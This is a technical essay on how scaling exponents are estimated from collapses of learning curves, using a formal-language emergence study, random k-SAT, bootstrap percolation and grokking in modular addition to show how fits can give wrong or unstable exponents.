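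The exponents also imply that the two transitions move further apart as the number of properties grows. If the descriptive type check starts to improve at a time proportional to the square root of the number of properties, and unscrambling at a time proportional to that number raised to the power 1.5, the ratio of the second time to the first is proportional to the number of properties. If unscrambling starts to improve 50% later than the type check with 18,000 properties, it would start 15 times as late with 180,000. With fewer than 12,000, unscrambling would start to improve first, before the network has learned the type constraints it supposedly builds on. So either the two power laws do not extend to languages that small, or unscrambling does not depend on the type constraints in this way.

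The prediction error shows a similar discrepancy. Lubana and colleagues report that the error curves for unscrambling and conditional generation bend a second time somewhere between 1,000 and 7,000 iterations, depending on the number of properties, and that these bends match the start of improvement in the type checks. This sevenfold range is much wider than the factor of 1.6 expected from a square-root law. It is close to the factor of 6.9 expected from an exponent of two, which is the exponent for negative log-likelihood in unscrambling, nearly the same quantity as the prediction error. But the range is rough, and the researchers give the same one for all three settings, so it cannot establish which exponent is correct.

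### Why they rescaled the vertical axis

Lubana and colleagues rescaled the vertical axis because their measures only stand in for the cluster size of the percolation model, and may depend on the number of properties in their own way. Two of the measures include a correction for size from the start. A property's rank tends to be a larger number when there are more candidates, so they divided it by the number of properties. For the top-K measure, they raised the cutoff in step with the size of a class, from 1,480 in the smallest language to 3,880 in the largest. (These figures are for 10 classes.)

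There is also an arithmetic reason to rescale average probability in free generation. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so if a class has 1,480 valid properties, their average probability cannot exceed 1/1,480, however well the network has learned the language. With 3,880 properties, the limit is 1/3,880. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of properties, which would justify a vertical exponent of −1 at the top of the curve without any fitting. The same factor may not apply near the transition, where the network is still far from the limit.

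The ceiling in unscrambling does not depend on the size of the language, because the right property is among the input words and a perfect network could always give it a probability close to 1. The descriptive type check also has the same floor and ceiling in every language with ten classes, so it is better evidence for an exponent of one half than average probability in free generation is.

### The unexplained three halves

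The percolation model predicts an exponent of one half for learning the descriptive constraints but gives no value for unscrambling. Lubana and colleagues leave explaining the exponent of three halves for unscrambling to future work. They suggest that the network has to learn a separate circuit for unscrambling, a set of internal parts that together do the job, on top of the grammar and type constraints. They expect this to cause a delay that "likely has some interaction with the complexity of the language". This delay could explain why unscrambling improves later than the type checks, but they do not derive an exponent from it.

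The 2024 preprint reports a result that the main text of the 2025 conference version omits. When the researchers doubled the number of entities from 900 to 1,800, the exponent for unscrambling rose from three halves to nearly two, while the exponent for descriptive type checks stayed at one half. The preprint treats this as a sign that the unscrambling exponent depends on other features of the language. The conference version's main text gives only the value of three halves for unscrambling and calls the scaling very clear.

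That change is hard to reconcile with a simple power law. Zucchet and colleagues fitted laws in which each feature of the task has its own power. The equivalent here, with E entities and K properties, would be

T = c × E^b × K^a.

Doubling E multiplies every transition time by 2^b, which changes the prefactor but not the exponent a. If the exponent for K really changes with E, no law of this form can be right.

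A sum of two terms could produce such a change. Take

T = p × K + q × E × K²,

where p and q are constants. If the two terms are equal, the local slope on logarithmic axes is 1.5. Doubling E doubles the second term and raises the slope to about 1.67. This formula is only an illustration, and the rise is smaller than the reported one, but it shows how an effective exponent can depend on a quantity that stays fixed throughout the sweep.

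The size of the change is also uncertain. With 1,800 entities, the curves for average probability in unscrambling lined up best with an exponent anywhere from 1.5 to 2. Even in the standard setting, a separate fit to the curves' breakpoints gave 1.4 instead of 1.5. Reducing the number of classes from ten to two, which makes each class five times as large, left the exponent for unscrambling accuracy at 1.5.

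The network may not even need the descriptive constraints for unscrambling. In an example from Lubana and colleagues, the scrambled words are a linking verb, an entity with its adjective and a property with its adjective. The grammar allows only one order for these words. To restore it, the network has to identify each word's part of speech and copy the word to the right place, but it does not need to have learned which properties are valid for which entities. That information might still help it narrow down the candidates. More properties also mean more words whose part of speech the network has to learn, so some delay in larger languages would be natural even if the classes played no part. However, this alone does not explain an exponent of 3/2.

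## How the exponent is estimated, and how precisely

The simplest way to pick the best trial power is to compare the rescaled plots by eye. Lubana and colleagues found most of their exponents this way. They preferred it to fitting because, except in unscrambling, they had trouble defining the transition point precisely enough for a program to find it.

Visual inspection can distinguish exponents that are far apart. Philipsen and Sciarra (2019), in *Finite size and cut-off effects on the Roberge-Weiss transition*, studied a phase transition in simulated quark matter whose exponent should be 1/3 for some quark masses and about 0.63 for others. Far from the masses where the exponent changes, they could rule out one value by looking at the two collapse plots. Close to those masses, they needed a numerical measure. Fischer and Vink (2010), in *Fluids with quenched disorder*, warn that collapses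 look good over a range of parameter values, so judging them by eye becomes unreliable.

A wrong exponent is easier to see when the sizes span a wider range. In the formal-language sweep, where size varies 2.62-fold, an exponent that is off by 0.1 shifts the largest language's curve relative to the smallest's by a factor of 2.62^0.1, or about 10%. On a plot 10 centimetres wide with a logarithmic axis from 10 to 100,000 iterations, that is about 1 millimetre. An error of 0.5 shifts it by 62%, or about 5 millimetres. The exponents that Lubana and colleagues read off their collapse plots are all multiples of one half or ranges between two such multiples, which is about as fine as this method allows. Vertical rescaling can hide even a difference of 0.5, as it did for average probability in free generation.

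### Locating each transition

The more conventional method is to find the transition point on each curve separately and then fit a power law to those points. Lubana and colleagues did this for unscrambling as a check. On a logarithmic axis, accuracy on descriptive sentences is roughly level at first and then rises roughly linearly. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, chose the breakpoint that minimised the mean squared error, and took it as the transition point. A power law with an exponent of 1.4 described the breakpoints fairly well, compared with 1.5 from the collapse plots.

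The last step of this method is to regress the logarithm of the transition point on the logarithm of size by ordinary least squares. The slope is the estimate of the exponent. The regression also gives a standard error, which collapsing the curves by eye does not. But it takes the transition points as given, so any bias in the rule for finding them carries over to the exponent.

A rule that places the transition at a fixed level of performance overestimates the exponent if larger tasks improve more slowly after the transition. Suppose accuracy rises by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in iterations in the smallest language, but by 16 points in the largest. A rule that requires a gain of 10 points places the transition at 3.2 times its true value in the smallest language and 4.2 times in the largest. Over a 2.62-fold range of sizes, this alone adds 0.3 to the exponent, so a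 true value of 0.5 would be estimated as 0.8. This bias could affect the formal-language experiment, because scores were lower in the larger languages.

A two-line fit avoids this problem because it estimates the slope of the rise separately for each curve. But if the rise is not quite straight, the breakpoint depends on how much of the rise the fit includes. In the formal-language experiment, full runs ended at the same iteration for every language, so the fit included less of the rise for larger languages.

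### Averaging over training runs

Researchers often average several runs before looking for the transition, which can blur a jump. Suppose three runs differ only in their random seed, and accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% at 8,000 steps in one, 10,000 in another and 13,000 in the last. The average climbs in three stages between 8,000 and 13,000 steps, although no single run improved gradually. With a hundred runs, the average would appear to rise smoothly.

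Zhao and colleagues documented a similar effect when they varied network size instead of training time. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using hundreds of seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs split into successes and failures, so the most common result jumped from low to high accuracy at a particular size, while the mean rose much more smoothly. On a counting task, they could pick out one seed for which accuracy jumped between neighbouring sizes and another for which it rose almost linearly. A researcher with only one run at each size could have reported either pattern.

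Blurring changes the exponent only if the relative variation between runs changes with problem size. In the example with three runs, a 5% threshold applied to the average puts the transition at 8,000 steps, when the fastest run jumps, while a 50% threshold puts it at 10,000. If the fastest run is always 20% ahead of a typical one, the 5% threshold makes every transition point too low by the same factor, and the exponent is unaffected. But if the fastest run is 20% ahead for the smallest task and 40% ahead for the largest, the 5% threshold lowers the exponent by 0.3 over a 2.62-fold range of problem sizes.

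Discarding runs that have not jumped by the end of training also makes the exponent too low, because only the fast runs remain for the largest tasks. A better method is to find the step at which each run jumps and take the median, counting runs that have not jumped as later than the last step. This works as long as more than half the runs jump. Zhao and colleagues separated the two sources of improvement in their averages by reporting both the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the mean accuracy of those runs.

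In the formal-language experiment, the blurring was probably slight because the transitions came at similar points for each seed, but three runs per language are too few to measure the variation. If transition times are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the measured value.

### A numerical measure of collapse

The other alternative to judging by eye is to have a computer calculate how far apart the rescaled curves are and search for the exponent that brings them closest. Bhattacharjee and Seno proposed a measure that does not require the shape of the common curve, which is seldom known. For a horizontal exponent a and a vertical exponent d, it is

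P(a, d) = [ (1/n) × Σ_p Σ_{j≠p} Σ_i | M_ij / N_j^d − E_p(t_ij / N_j^a) |^q ]^(1/q).

M_ij is the i-th measurement of performance on the task of size N_j, made at time t_ij. E_p is the rescaled curve for the reference size N_p, and n is the number of comparisons. Bhattacharjee and Seno set q to 1, which makes P the average vertical distance between the curves. If the vertical axis needs no rescaling, d is 0 and the search varies only a.

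The calculation goes as follows.

1. Rescale all the curves with the trial exponents.
2. Take one curve as the reference and measure the vertical distance from it to every point of the other curves.
3. Repeat with each curve as the reference, and average all the distances.
4. Change the exponents and start again, until the average is as small as possible.

Measurements on different curves rarely fall at the same rescaled time, so comparing them requires values of the reference curve between its measured points. Bhattacharjee and Seno interpolate with a polynomial through four neighbouring points. They do not extrapolate, so the sum over i includes only points whose rescaled times lie within the reference curve's measured range.

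In a simple example, one task is four times as large as another. Accuracy on the smaller task rises linearly from 0 at 1,000 steps to 100% at 2,000, where the measurements end. Accuracy on the larger task rises linearly from 0 at 2,000 steps to 100% at 4,000. The correct exponent is one half, which makes the distance between the rescaled curves zero everywhere. Using a trial exponent of 0.4 means dividing the larger task's times by 4^0.4, or about 1.74, before comparing them with the smaller task's.

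| Steps on the larger task | Equivalent steps on the smaller task | Accuracy, larger task | Accuracy, smaller task | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,149 | 0% | 15% | 15 |
| 2,500 | 1,436 | 25% | 44% | 19 |
| 3,000 | 1,723 | 50% | 72% | 22 |
| 3,500 | 2,010 | 75% | not measured | no overlap |

The average distance is about 19 percentage points. This average excludes the last point, although the smaller task's accuracy would probably have stayed at 100%. As the trial exponent changes, points enter and leave the overlap, so the search compares averages over slightly different sets of points.

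Bhattacharjee and Seno tested the measure on models with exactly known exponents. One was a model of a crystal, for which they calculated the specific heat at sizes from 10 to 90. Both exponents are exactly 1, ignoring signs, and the search found 0.997 and 0.98. They also added random noise in proportion to the data. The estimates hardly changed until the noise reached about 10%, then began to drift.

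This measure suits emergence curves less well than specific heats, because emergence curves can have long plateaus where they all agree whatever the exponent. If nine tenths of the compared points lie on a plateau, only a tenth of the points in the average help determine the exponent. Comparing the curves only in a window around the transition avoids this problem, but the result may then depend on the window. Philipsen and Sciarra dealt with this by repeating their analysis with narrower and narrower windows and extrapolating the exponent to zero width.

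Leaving the vertical exponent free allows a false solution. Dividing performance by a very high power of size makes all the values tiny, so the distances between them approach zero even if the transitions are far apart. A search that starts close to the right answer may never find this false solution, but a wide search can. A wide search is still necessary because, as *Localization renormalization and quantum Hall systems* points out, the program may otherwise settle in a local minimum.

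Vertical rescaling can shrink the distances between the data points and the common curve without improving the collapse. Comparing those distances with the noise in the data avoids this problem, because rescaling shrinks both by the same factor. *Measurement-induced phase transition for free fermions above one dimension* (2023) does this with a reduced chi-squared, a standard statistic that is near 1 when the points miss the fitted curve by about as much as expected from their error bars. The common curve comes from a local fit to the data from all sizes.

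Fischer and Vink judge a collapse by a ratio that is easy to interpret. At each point on the rescaled axis, they divide the spread between the curves by the typical statistical uncertainty of a curve, then average the result over a window. If the ratio is below 1, they call the curves fully consistent with a perfect collapse. In data from a model magnet with random local fields, the consistent region agreed with the expected vertical exponent of about 1.5 and excluded the competing values of 0 and 2. For a fluid with fixed obstacles, the preferred value was again about 1.5, but a wide range of exponents remained acceptable, so they could not estimate it precisely. The sides of the simulated boxes ranged only from 7 to 12, a factor of 1.7, and using about 10,000 random configurations at each size did not make up for this narrow range.

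### Error bars

Melchert's guide to automatic scaling analysis noted in 2009 that there was no consensus on how to do such an analysis properly, and practice still varies in how researchers calculate the uncertainty. One method uses the shape of the measure around its minimum. If a small change in the exponent makes the collapse much worse, the minimum is narrow and the error bar short. Bhattacharjee and Seno change the best exponent a₀ by a fraction η, usually 1%, and calculate

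Δa = η × a₀ / √( 2 × ln[ P(a₀ + η a₀) / P(a₀) ] ).

Suppose the best exponent is 0.5, and raising it to 0.505 makes the average distance 2% larger. Then Δa = 0.005 / √(2 ln 1.02) ≈ 0.025. With several exponents, the calculation uses the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes the curvature in every direction.

This width is not a confidence interval, because the formula contains neither the number of runs nor the differences between them. Bhattacharjee and Seno read it mainly as a sign of how far the data depart from perfect scaling. When they replaced the exact specific heats in the crystal model with values from its limiting curve, the errors shrank from 0.04 and 0.06 to 0.004. The width was misleading in another test, on a model of dimers (pairs of neighbouring sites) covering a grid. The search gave 0.945 with an error of 0.02, but the exact value is 1, almost three times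 the stated error away.

Resampling gives an interval that does reflect the variation between runs. In a bootstrap over seeds, a researcher randomly draws runs with replacement at each problem size, as many as there were originally, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis, starting from the averaging, to get a new exponent. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the exponents form the interval. Philipsen and Sciarra used this approach with simulation data, minimising their measure again for each resample. *Percolation of Vortices in the 3D Abelian Lattice Higgs Model* (2007) uses the jackknife, a related method that leaves out one part of the data at a time, and also applies it to the entire procedure.

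Resampling adds no information to the runs. With three seeds, there are only ten different bootstrap samples at each size, and the bootstrap understates the standard error of the mean by about 18%.

Philipsen and Sciarra also ran two checks that would be easy to copy for learning curves. First, they estimated the exponent by an ordinary fit as well as by collapse. The two estimates agreed, although the collapse gave smaller errors. Second, they repeated the analysis without the smallest or the largest system to see whether the exponent drifted. For one quark mass, it fell clearly when they dropped the smallest system and added a larger one. Such a drift means the fitted value is an effective exponent that still depends on the system sizes in the sample.

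### Different exponents with similar collapses

Even a correctly calculated error bar covers only the errors included in the model. For example, *Avalanche Spatial Structure and Multivariable Scaling Functions* estimates the exponent that describes how an avalanche's height grows with its width, which earlier studies had put at 0.63. A joint fit to the sizes, heights and widths of simulated avalanches gave 0.6155, with a standard error of 0.0004. A fit to the same kind of avalanches, seen through a window that cuts some of them off, gave 0.68. The two fits differ by more than a hundred times the first standard error.

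The researchers then collapsed the data with each set of exponents, and the plots were similar in quality. For the heights, the set with 0.62 lined up the largest avalanches better, and the set with 0.68 the smaller ones. Across all their methods of measuring the exponent, they found values from 0.62 to 0.72, and any value in this range could describe all their data about equally well.

Standard errors account for noise in the data but not for flaws in the formula. Here the formula was an approximation, and its parameters could compensate for one another, so the researchers calculated a larger, systematic error from how badly the best fit missed the data. In the first fit, this systematic error was typically about 64 times the standard error, which made it 0.02 for the exponent in question. The researchers suspected that even this was too small. They wrote that the similar plots might also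 mean that collapses leave out important corrections or are "not a reliable way of verifying the values of critical exponents".

In a learning experiment, more training runs would narrow the statistical interval around the value the chosen formula gives, but they would not correct that value if it is wrong.

### What the formal-language sweep can resolve

The formal-language sweep has 16 sizes, but the largest is only about 2.6 times the smallest. The standard error of a fitted slope is the scatter of the points around the line divided by the square root of Σ(x_j − x̄)², where x_j is the natural logarithm of the j-th size and x̄ is the mean of these logarithms. This square root is 1.17 for the 16 sizes. If the transition points scatter by 10% around the true law, the standard error of the exponent is about 0.09 and the 95% interval is about ±0.18. With 5% scatter, the interval is about ±0.09.

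The main contrast in the results, between an exponent of one half for the descriptive type check and three halves for unscrambling, is clear despite random error of this size, because the delays they predict differ by a factor of 2.6. Exponents of 1.4 and 1.5 are harder to tell apart, since they predict that the transition comes 3.85 and 4.24 times as late in the largest language as in the smallest. Both of these estimates come from the same experiment, so their difference mostly reflects the method and suggests an uncertainty of at least 0.1 before allowing for variation between runs.

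A second problem is that laws other than pure powers can produce the same numbers. The next table shows what a power-law fit would return for several laws over this range, where K is the number of properties.

| True law for the transition point | Largest language relative to smallest | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| √K | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| √K × log K | 1.78 | 0.60 |
| K | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| K × log K | 2.88 | 1.10 |
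| constant + K, with a constant 1.6 times the K part at the smallest size | 1.62 | 0.50 |

A logarithmic factor adds about 0.1 to the exponent and is almost impossible to detect. For K between 14,800 and 38,800, K × log K stays within about 0.1% of the power law that matches it at both ends. The quality of the fit therefore cannot rule out a logarithmic factor. Only the value of the exponent could, and a difference of 0.1 is no larger than the gap between the two methods' estimates. This matters because logarithmic factors are common in learning problems. For example, the time needed to see each of K equally likely items at least once grows as K × log K.

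A constant delay has a larger effect, and in the opposite direction. If T = d + c × K^a, the slope on logarithmic axes is

a × c K^a / (d + c K^a),

which is the true exponent multiplied by the share of the transition time that depends on size. In the last row of the table, this share rises from 38% in the smallest language to 62% in the largest. It averages one half, so a linear law looks like a square-root law. The two curves differ by less than 3% anywhere in between, which is well within the likely error of a transition point.

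Such a delay may arise because the network cannot make progress on the descriptive constraints until it has learned the grammar and the relative constraints, which takes about 1,000 iterations in every language. If those iterations are a fixed part of the roughly 10,000 that pass before the descriptive type check starts its later climb in the standard language, a true exponent of 0.5 would be measured as 0.46 and a true exponent of 1 as 0.92. The early phases are therefore too short to make a linear law look like a square root, which would take a delay of about 5,700 iterations, although some other fixed delay could do so.

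The same delay could explain a fitted exponent of 1.4 for unscrambling. If improvement also starts at around 10,000 iterations in the standard language, a fixed delay of 1,000 iterations would make a true exponent of 1.5 appear as 1.39. The delay would also lower the estimate from a collapse, so it does not explain why the two methods disagree.

### What a study should report

An exponent is best reported with the range of sizes used to fit it, because the range limits the precision more than the number of sizes does. With 10% scatter, spreading the same 16 sizes evenly on a logarithmic scale over a hundredfold range would narrow the 95% interval from ±0.18 to about ±0.04. But with an exponent of 1.5, the transition in the largest task would then come 1,000 times as late as in the smallest, so a study may have to settle for a narrow range and a wide interval.

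A study should also state its rule for finding the transition, and the estimate is more convincing if a different rule gives a similar value. Lubana and colleagues give a rule for unscrambling and compare the result with the collapse, but for the other measures readers have to rely on the plots. They report the exponents 1.4 and 1.5 without intervals. If readers had the transition point of each run at each size, they could calculate intervals and see whether the variation between runs grows with size.

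The interval for the exponent should come from resampling whole runs, and the power law should be compared with laws that include a logarithm or a constant delay. If several laws fit about equally well, the result should be given as the range of exponents they allow. A slightly better fit within the sweep is weak evidence for an alternative law, because that law has an extra parameter or a different form. A better test is to predict the result for a size left out of the fit.

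The held-out size has to be well outside the fitted range. If a researcher fits the formal-language data up to 32,400 properties and predicts the transition at 38,800, exponents of 0.5 and 1 that agree at 32,400 would give predictions only 9% apart. The square-root law and the linear law with a constant delay, which are within 3% of each other throughout the sweep, would differ by 14% at 77,600 properties and by a factor of two at 388,000. K × log K would be within about 3% of its matching power law even at 388,000 properties, so no practical sweep is likely to separate those two. Researchers need a theory that predicts whether the logarithm should be there.

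## Clean collapses that gave wrong or unstable exponents

Several groups fitted exponents to random k-SAT, a standard test problem in computer science, and some of those exponents came from good collapses. A short proof later showed that most of the fitted values were impossible.

### Random logic formulas

A k-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause lists k variables with a value for each, as in "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₃ is true", and is satisfied if at least one of them has its listed value. The formula is solvable if some choice of values satisfies every clause. Random formulas are almost always solvable when there are few clauses per variable and almost never when there are many. For k = 3, the switch comes at about 4.2 clauses per variable and becomes sharper as n grows.

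In *2+ P-SAT*, Monasson, Zecchina and colleagues measured the switch by adding random clauses to a formula until it became unsolvable, using 10,000 to 40,000 formulas of each size. They then multiplied the distance from the threshold by n^(1/ν), the standard rescaling for a fixed threshold with a shrinking window. For 3-SAT, with 50 to 250 variables, they obtained ν = 1.5. 2-SAT has a fast algorithm, so they could test up to 10,000 variables, and they obtained ν = 2.8.

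Because the threshold drifted with size, they could only require the rescaled curves to be parallel, not to coincide, and this relied on an assumption they called ad hoc. With further corrections, they found that ν for 2-SAT might be as large as 3, the value mathematicians later proved.

Wilson's *On the critical exponents of random k-SAT* compares the published exponent estimates with the values that proofs allow if the width follows a power law at all.

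| k | Estimated ν | Proved ν |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 to 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 ± 0.1 | at least 2 |
| 4 | 1.25 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |
| 5 | 1.10 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |
| 6 | 1.05 ± 0.05 | at least 2 |

The estimate differs from the true value by at least five times its stated error for k = 3 and at least 19 times for k = 6.

The exponent ν describes the width of the transition, not its position. Counted in clauses, the position grows roughly in proportion to n whatever ν is, while the width grows as n^(1 − 1/ν), which is n^(1/3) for ν = 1.5 and n^(1/2) for ν = 2. With ν = 1, which several researchers expected for large k, the width in clauses would not depend on n. A fit can get a width exponent wrong in the same way as a shift exponent.

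Fits to the threshold's position also gave unstable exponents. Wilson reports that Crawford and Auton modelled the number of clauses at which half the formulas are solvable as a multiple of n plus a correction proportional to n^(1 − 1/ν). They first got ν = 1 and later ν = 3/5. With ν = 3/5, the correction would shrink to less than one clause in large formulas.

Wilson's proof relies on clauses, which Wilson calls bystanders, that cannot affect whether a formula has a solution. A clause is a bystander if it contains a variable that appears in no other clause, because that variable can be set to satisfy the clause without affecting the others. In large random formulas, the number of bystanders is proportional to n and varies by about √n from one formula to the next. Two formulas with the same total number of clauses can therefore differ by about √n in the number of clauses that decide whether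 a solution exists. As a result, in a plot against the total number of clauses, the switch from solvable to unsolvable must spread over at least about √n clauses.

To make this exact, Wilson takes a formula somewhat longer than needed, marks its bystanders and draws clauses from it in random order. The formula becomes unsolvable when one particular relevant clause, say the ℓ-th, is drawn. The number of relevant clauses drawn by any given point varies over a range of about √n, so the chance that the next clause is the ℓ-th relevant one is at most about 1/√n. Each new clause therefore lowers the probability of a solution by no more than that. Lowering it from two thirds to one third takes at least on the order of √n clauses, so ν must be at least 2.

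The argument would be trivial if the total number of clauses were random, because it would vary by about √n. Wilson's result also covers formulas with a fixed number of clauses, where a sharper switch had seemed possible.

At the sizes people could simulate, however, the guaranteed blur is tiny. For 3-SAT, Wilson proves that the probability of a formula being satisfiable takes at least 0.0005 × √n clauses to fall from two thirds to one third, which reaches one clause at about four million variables. Near the threshold, only about one clause in 100,000 is a bystander, so most formulas with 250 variables and 1,050 clauses contain none. Wilson mentions a broader rule that also sets aside clauses with a variable that always appears with the same required value. In such a formula, it would catch at least six or so clauses, which is still very few.

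A ν of 1.5 may therefore describe formulas of 50 to 250 variables quite accurately. Suppose the width is the sum of a term that grows as n^(1/3) and another that grows as n^(1/2), and that the second makes up 10% of the total at 250 variables. A fit from 50 to 250 variables would give ν ≈ 1.53. The second term would not be as large as the first until about 130 million variables, although it alone determines the value that ν approaches as n grows, which is 2.

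Researchers used small formulas because the time needed for a complete search grows exponentially with size near the threshold, as Altarelli and colleagues explain. In *Finite-size scaling in random K-satisfiability problems*, Lee, Ha and colleagues (2010) instead used local search, which starts from random values and keeps changing variables in clauses that fail. Local search handles larger formulas but cannot show that a formula has no solution, so the transition it measures is the point where the search stops succeeding. For 3-SAT they found ν = 2 with a simple random walk, which fails above 2.67 clauses per variable, and ν = 3 with a tuned search, which fails above about 4.19. Both fits needed logarithmic corrections. These values do not settle the exponent for the disappearance of solutions, but the study gives an idea of the sizes required. Lee and colleagues warn of serious small-system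 effects up to about 1,000 variables, four times the largest size in the earlier 3-SAT collapse.

### Bootstrap percolation

In bootstrap percolation, each site of an L × L grid starts infected with probability p. A healthy site becomes infected once at least two of its four neighbours are infected, and no site recovers. Whether the infection fills the grid or gets stuck depends on p × log L. For very large grids, the value of p × log L at which the outcome switches settles at a constant λ.

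Simulations of grids up to 28,800 sites wide gave λ = 0.245 ± 0.015. Holroyd (2002), in *Sharp Metastability Threshold for Two-Dimensional Bootstrap Percolation*, proved that λ is π²/18, or about 0.548. For a modified rule, under which a site needs at least one infected horizontal neighbour and one infected vertical neighbour, simulations gave 0.47 ± 0.02, but the proved value is π²/6, or about 1.645.

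Hartarsky and Teixeira (2024), in *Bootstrap percolation is local*, recount earlier failures, in which simulations suggested a critical density above zero on some infinite grids and mathematicians then proved it to be zero. Simulations have given wrong predictions so often that researchers speak of the bootstrap percolation paradox.

In Holroyd's explanation of the threshold, a small infected patch somewhere on the grid has to grow to a width of several times 1/p. After that, there is almost always an infected site along each side, so the patch keeps growing. The probability that such a patch forms at a given place is only about exp(−2λ/p), but there are about L² places. One is therefore likely to form when L² is about exp(2λ/p), which is when p × log L is about λ.

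Gravner and Holroyd (2007), in *Slow Convergence in Bootstrap Percolation*, showed why this formula is so inaccurate on real grids. The estimate assumes that the patch stays roughly square, but a patch can also grow sideways for a while and then catch up in the other direction. Each such path is less likely than square growth, but there are so many that together they raise the probability by a factor of at least exp(c/√p), for some constant c. The threshold at finite L therefore lies below λ by at least an amount proportional to 1/√(log L). Halving that amount requires raising L to the fourth power, which takes a grid 28,800 sites wide to one about 7 × 10¹⁷ sites wide.

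For the modified rule, Gravner and Holroyd found that the threshold is still more than 2% below its limit when L is 10⁵⁰⁰, and more than 1% below when L is 10³⁰⁰⁰.

Meanwhile, the transition's width on the p × log L axis shrinks roughly as 1/log L, much faster than the distance to the limit. The curves steepen around a nearly constant value that is still less than half its limit. A researcher who saw this would naturally, but wrongly, conclude that the value had settled.

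An exponent came out wrong here as well as the constant. After Holroyd's proof, one group fitted the simulated thresholds with the correct limit and a free correction, and obtained π²/18 − 0.45 × (log L)^(−0.2). The proved power is −0.5, so using the exact limit did not give them the right exponent for the approach to it.

Hartarsky and Teixeira have since calculated the size of the correction. The time until infection reaches a given site on an infinite grid is about

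exp(0.548/p − 7.05/√p),

with a smaller error term in the exponent. At p = 0.016, about the lowest density that even massive simulations had reached, the first term is 34 and the second is 56. The supposed correction is larger than the leading term, so no fit there could have isolated the leading one. The two are equal at a density of about 0.006, and the second falls to a tenth of the first only at about 0.00006.

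They also found a way to reach such densities. They proved that growth from a single patch gives almost the same infection time as the full process, in which many patches can merge. They therefore only had to follow one growing rectangle, whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly, without random sampling. The amount of computation grows roughly as 1/p² instead of exp(1/p). With modest computing resources they reached p ≈ 0.0000076 for a close variant of the model, and from those results alone they estimated the constants of the first and second terms to within about 0.6% and 2%. Simulated estimates of the first constant had typically been off by more than 50%.

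The simulated value is still useful. *The Metastability Threshold for Modified Bootstrap Percolation in d Dimensions* notes that a typical physical system might have 10²⁰ particles, far more than a simulation can handle but possibly still too few for the threshold to be close to its limit. For a system of a given size, the effective value at that size is what matters, but comparing it with a theory of the limit is misleading.

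### Grokking in modular addition

In both cases, a theorem exposed the error. Learning experiments rarely have a theorem to check against, so Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, relied on a sequence of tests that their data could fail.

Their networks learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime p, as on a clock with p hours. Grokking, the delayed improvement on unseen examples, is well known on this task. The problem size is p, and the control variable is the fraction f of the p² possible sums used for training, rather than training time. They trained a small transformer for up to 40,000 steps and averaged measurements from late in training, so their curves show the network's final state rather than how long it took to reach it.

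The main sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80, with 50 random seeds for each combination. A second sweep concentrated on the transition, with six primes from 149 to 397 and eleven fractions from 0.36 to 0.46. The order parameter measures how organised the network's internal activity is on sums held out of training. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance along the five strongest directions to the variance along all the others. It is low when activity is spread over many directions and high when a few dominate, as they do once the network has learned the regular structure of the task.

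| Test | Main sweep | Second sweep | What would have counted against a transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the curves steepen as p grows? | yes | no separate result | no steepening |
| Do curves for different p cross at one fraction? | near 0.390, spread 0.057 | near 0.418, spread 0.019 | crossings that drift steadily with p, or disappear in the second sweep |
| Does the peak variation between seeds keep growing? | yes, by 11.4 AIC points | yes, by 16.8 AIC points | a peak that levels off |

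The second test uses a ratio called the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the brackets are averages over seeds. If m equals a power of p times a function of the rescaled distance from the threshold, the power of p cancels in the ratio. At the threshold itself the rescaled distance is zero for every p, so U has the same value for every size and the curves cross. This locates the threshold without any exponent, and no vertical rescaling can hide a failure.

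The crossings are good evidence of a common threshold but locate it only roughly. The estimate moved by 0.028 between sweeps, more than the spread within the second sweep. The main sweep had no fractions between 0.35 and 0.40 or between 0.40 and 0.50, so interpolation may explain the difference. Bi and colleagues also excluded crossings outside the main group. All the seeds at a given prime and fraction shared the same training examples, so the 50 seeds do not show how much a different choice of examples would have mattered.

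The third test distinguishes a transition from a smooth crossover, a change that stays gradual however large the task becomes. Variation between seeds should peak near a true transition, and the peak should keep growing with p. In a crossover, the peak should level off. Bi and colleagues fitted a power law and a levelling curve to the peak heights and compared them by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores a fit by its squared error plus a penalty for each parameter. Both curves have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on their errors. With one peak per prime, a gap of 11.4 over 13 primes means the levelling curve had about 2.4 times the squared error of the power law. A gap of 16.8 over six primes means it had about 16 times the error. That is strong evidence against this particular curve, but six points cannot exclude a crossover that levels off later or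 in another way. Bi and colleagues describe their comparison as a test against one simple alternative.

They then asked whether the transition is continuous or an abrupt jump between two states, but left the question open. The lowest value of U, extrapolated to very large p, was about zero in the main sweep, which slightly favours a continuous transition. In the second sweep it was −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a jump. Near a jump, some seeds should end in one state and some in the other, but the results for individual seeds formed a single group.

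Bi and colleagues tried to measure the width exponent 1/ν, the power with which the window narrows as p grows. Their estimates ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which pair of primes they compared. From p = 53 to p = 251, an exponent of 0.5 would narrow the window to about half its width, and an exponent of 3.0 to about a hundredth. Yet a collapse with a single exponent looked excellent. Its reduced chi-squared was below 0.01 instead of near 1, so the points typically missed the common curve by less than a tenth of their error bars. Bi and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting or too narrow a range of sizes, and declined to report an exponent.

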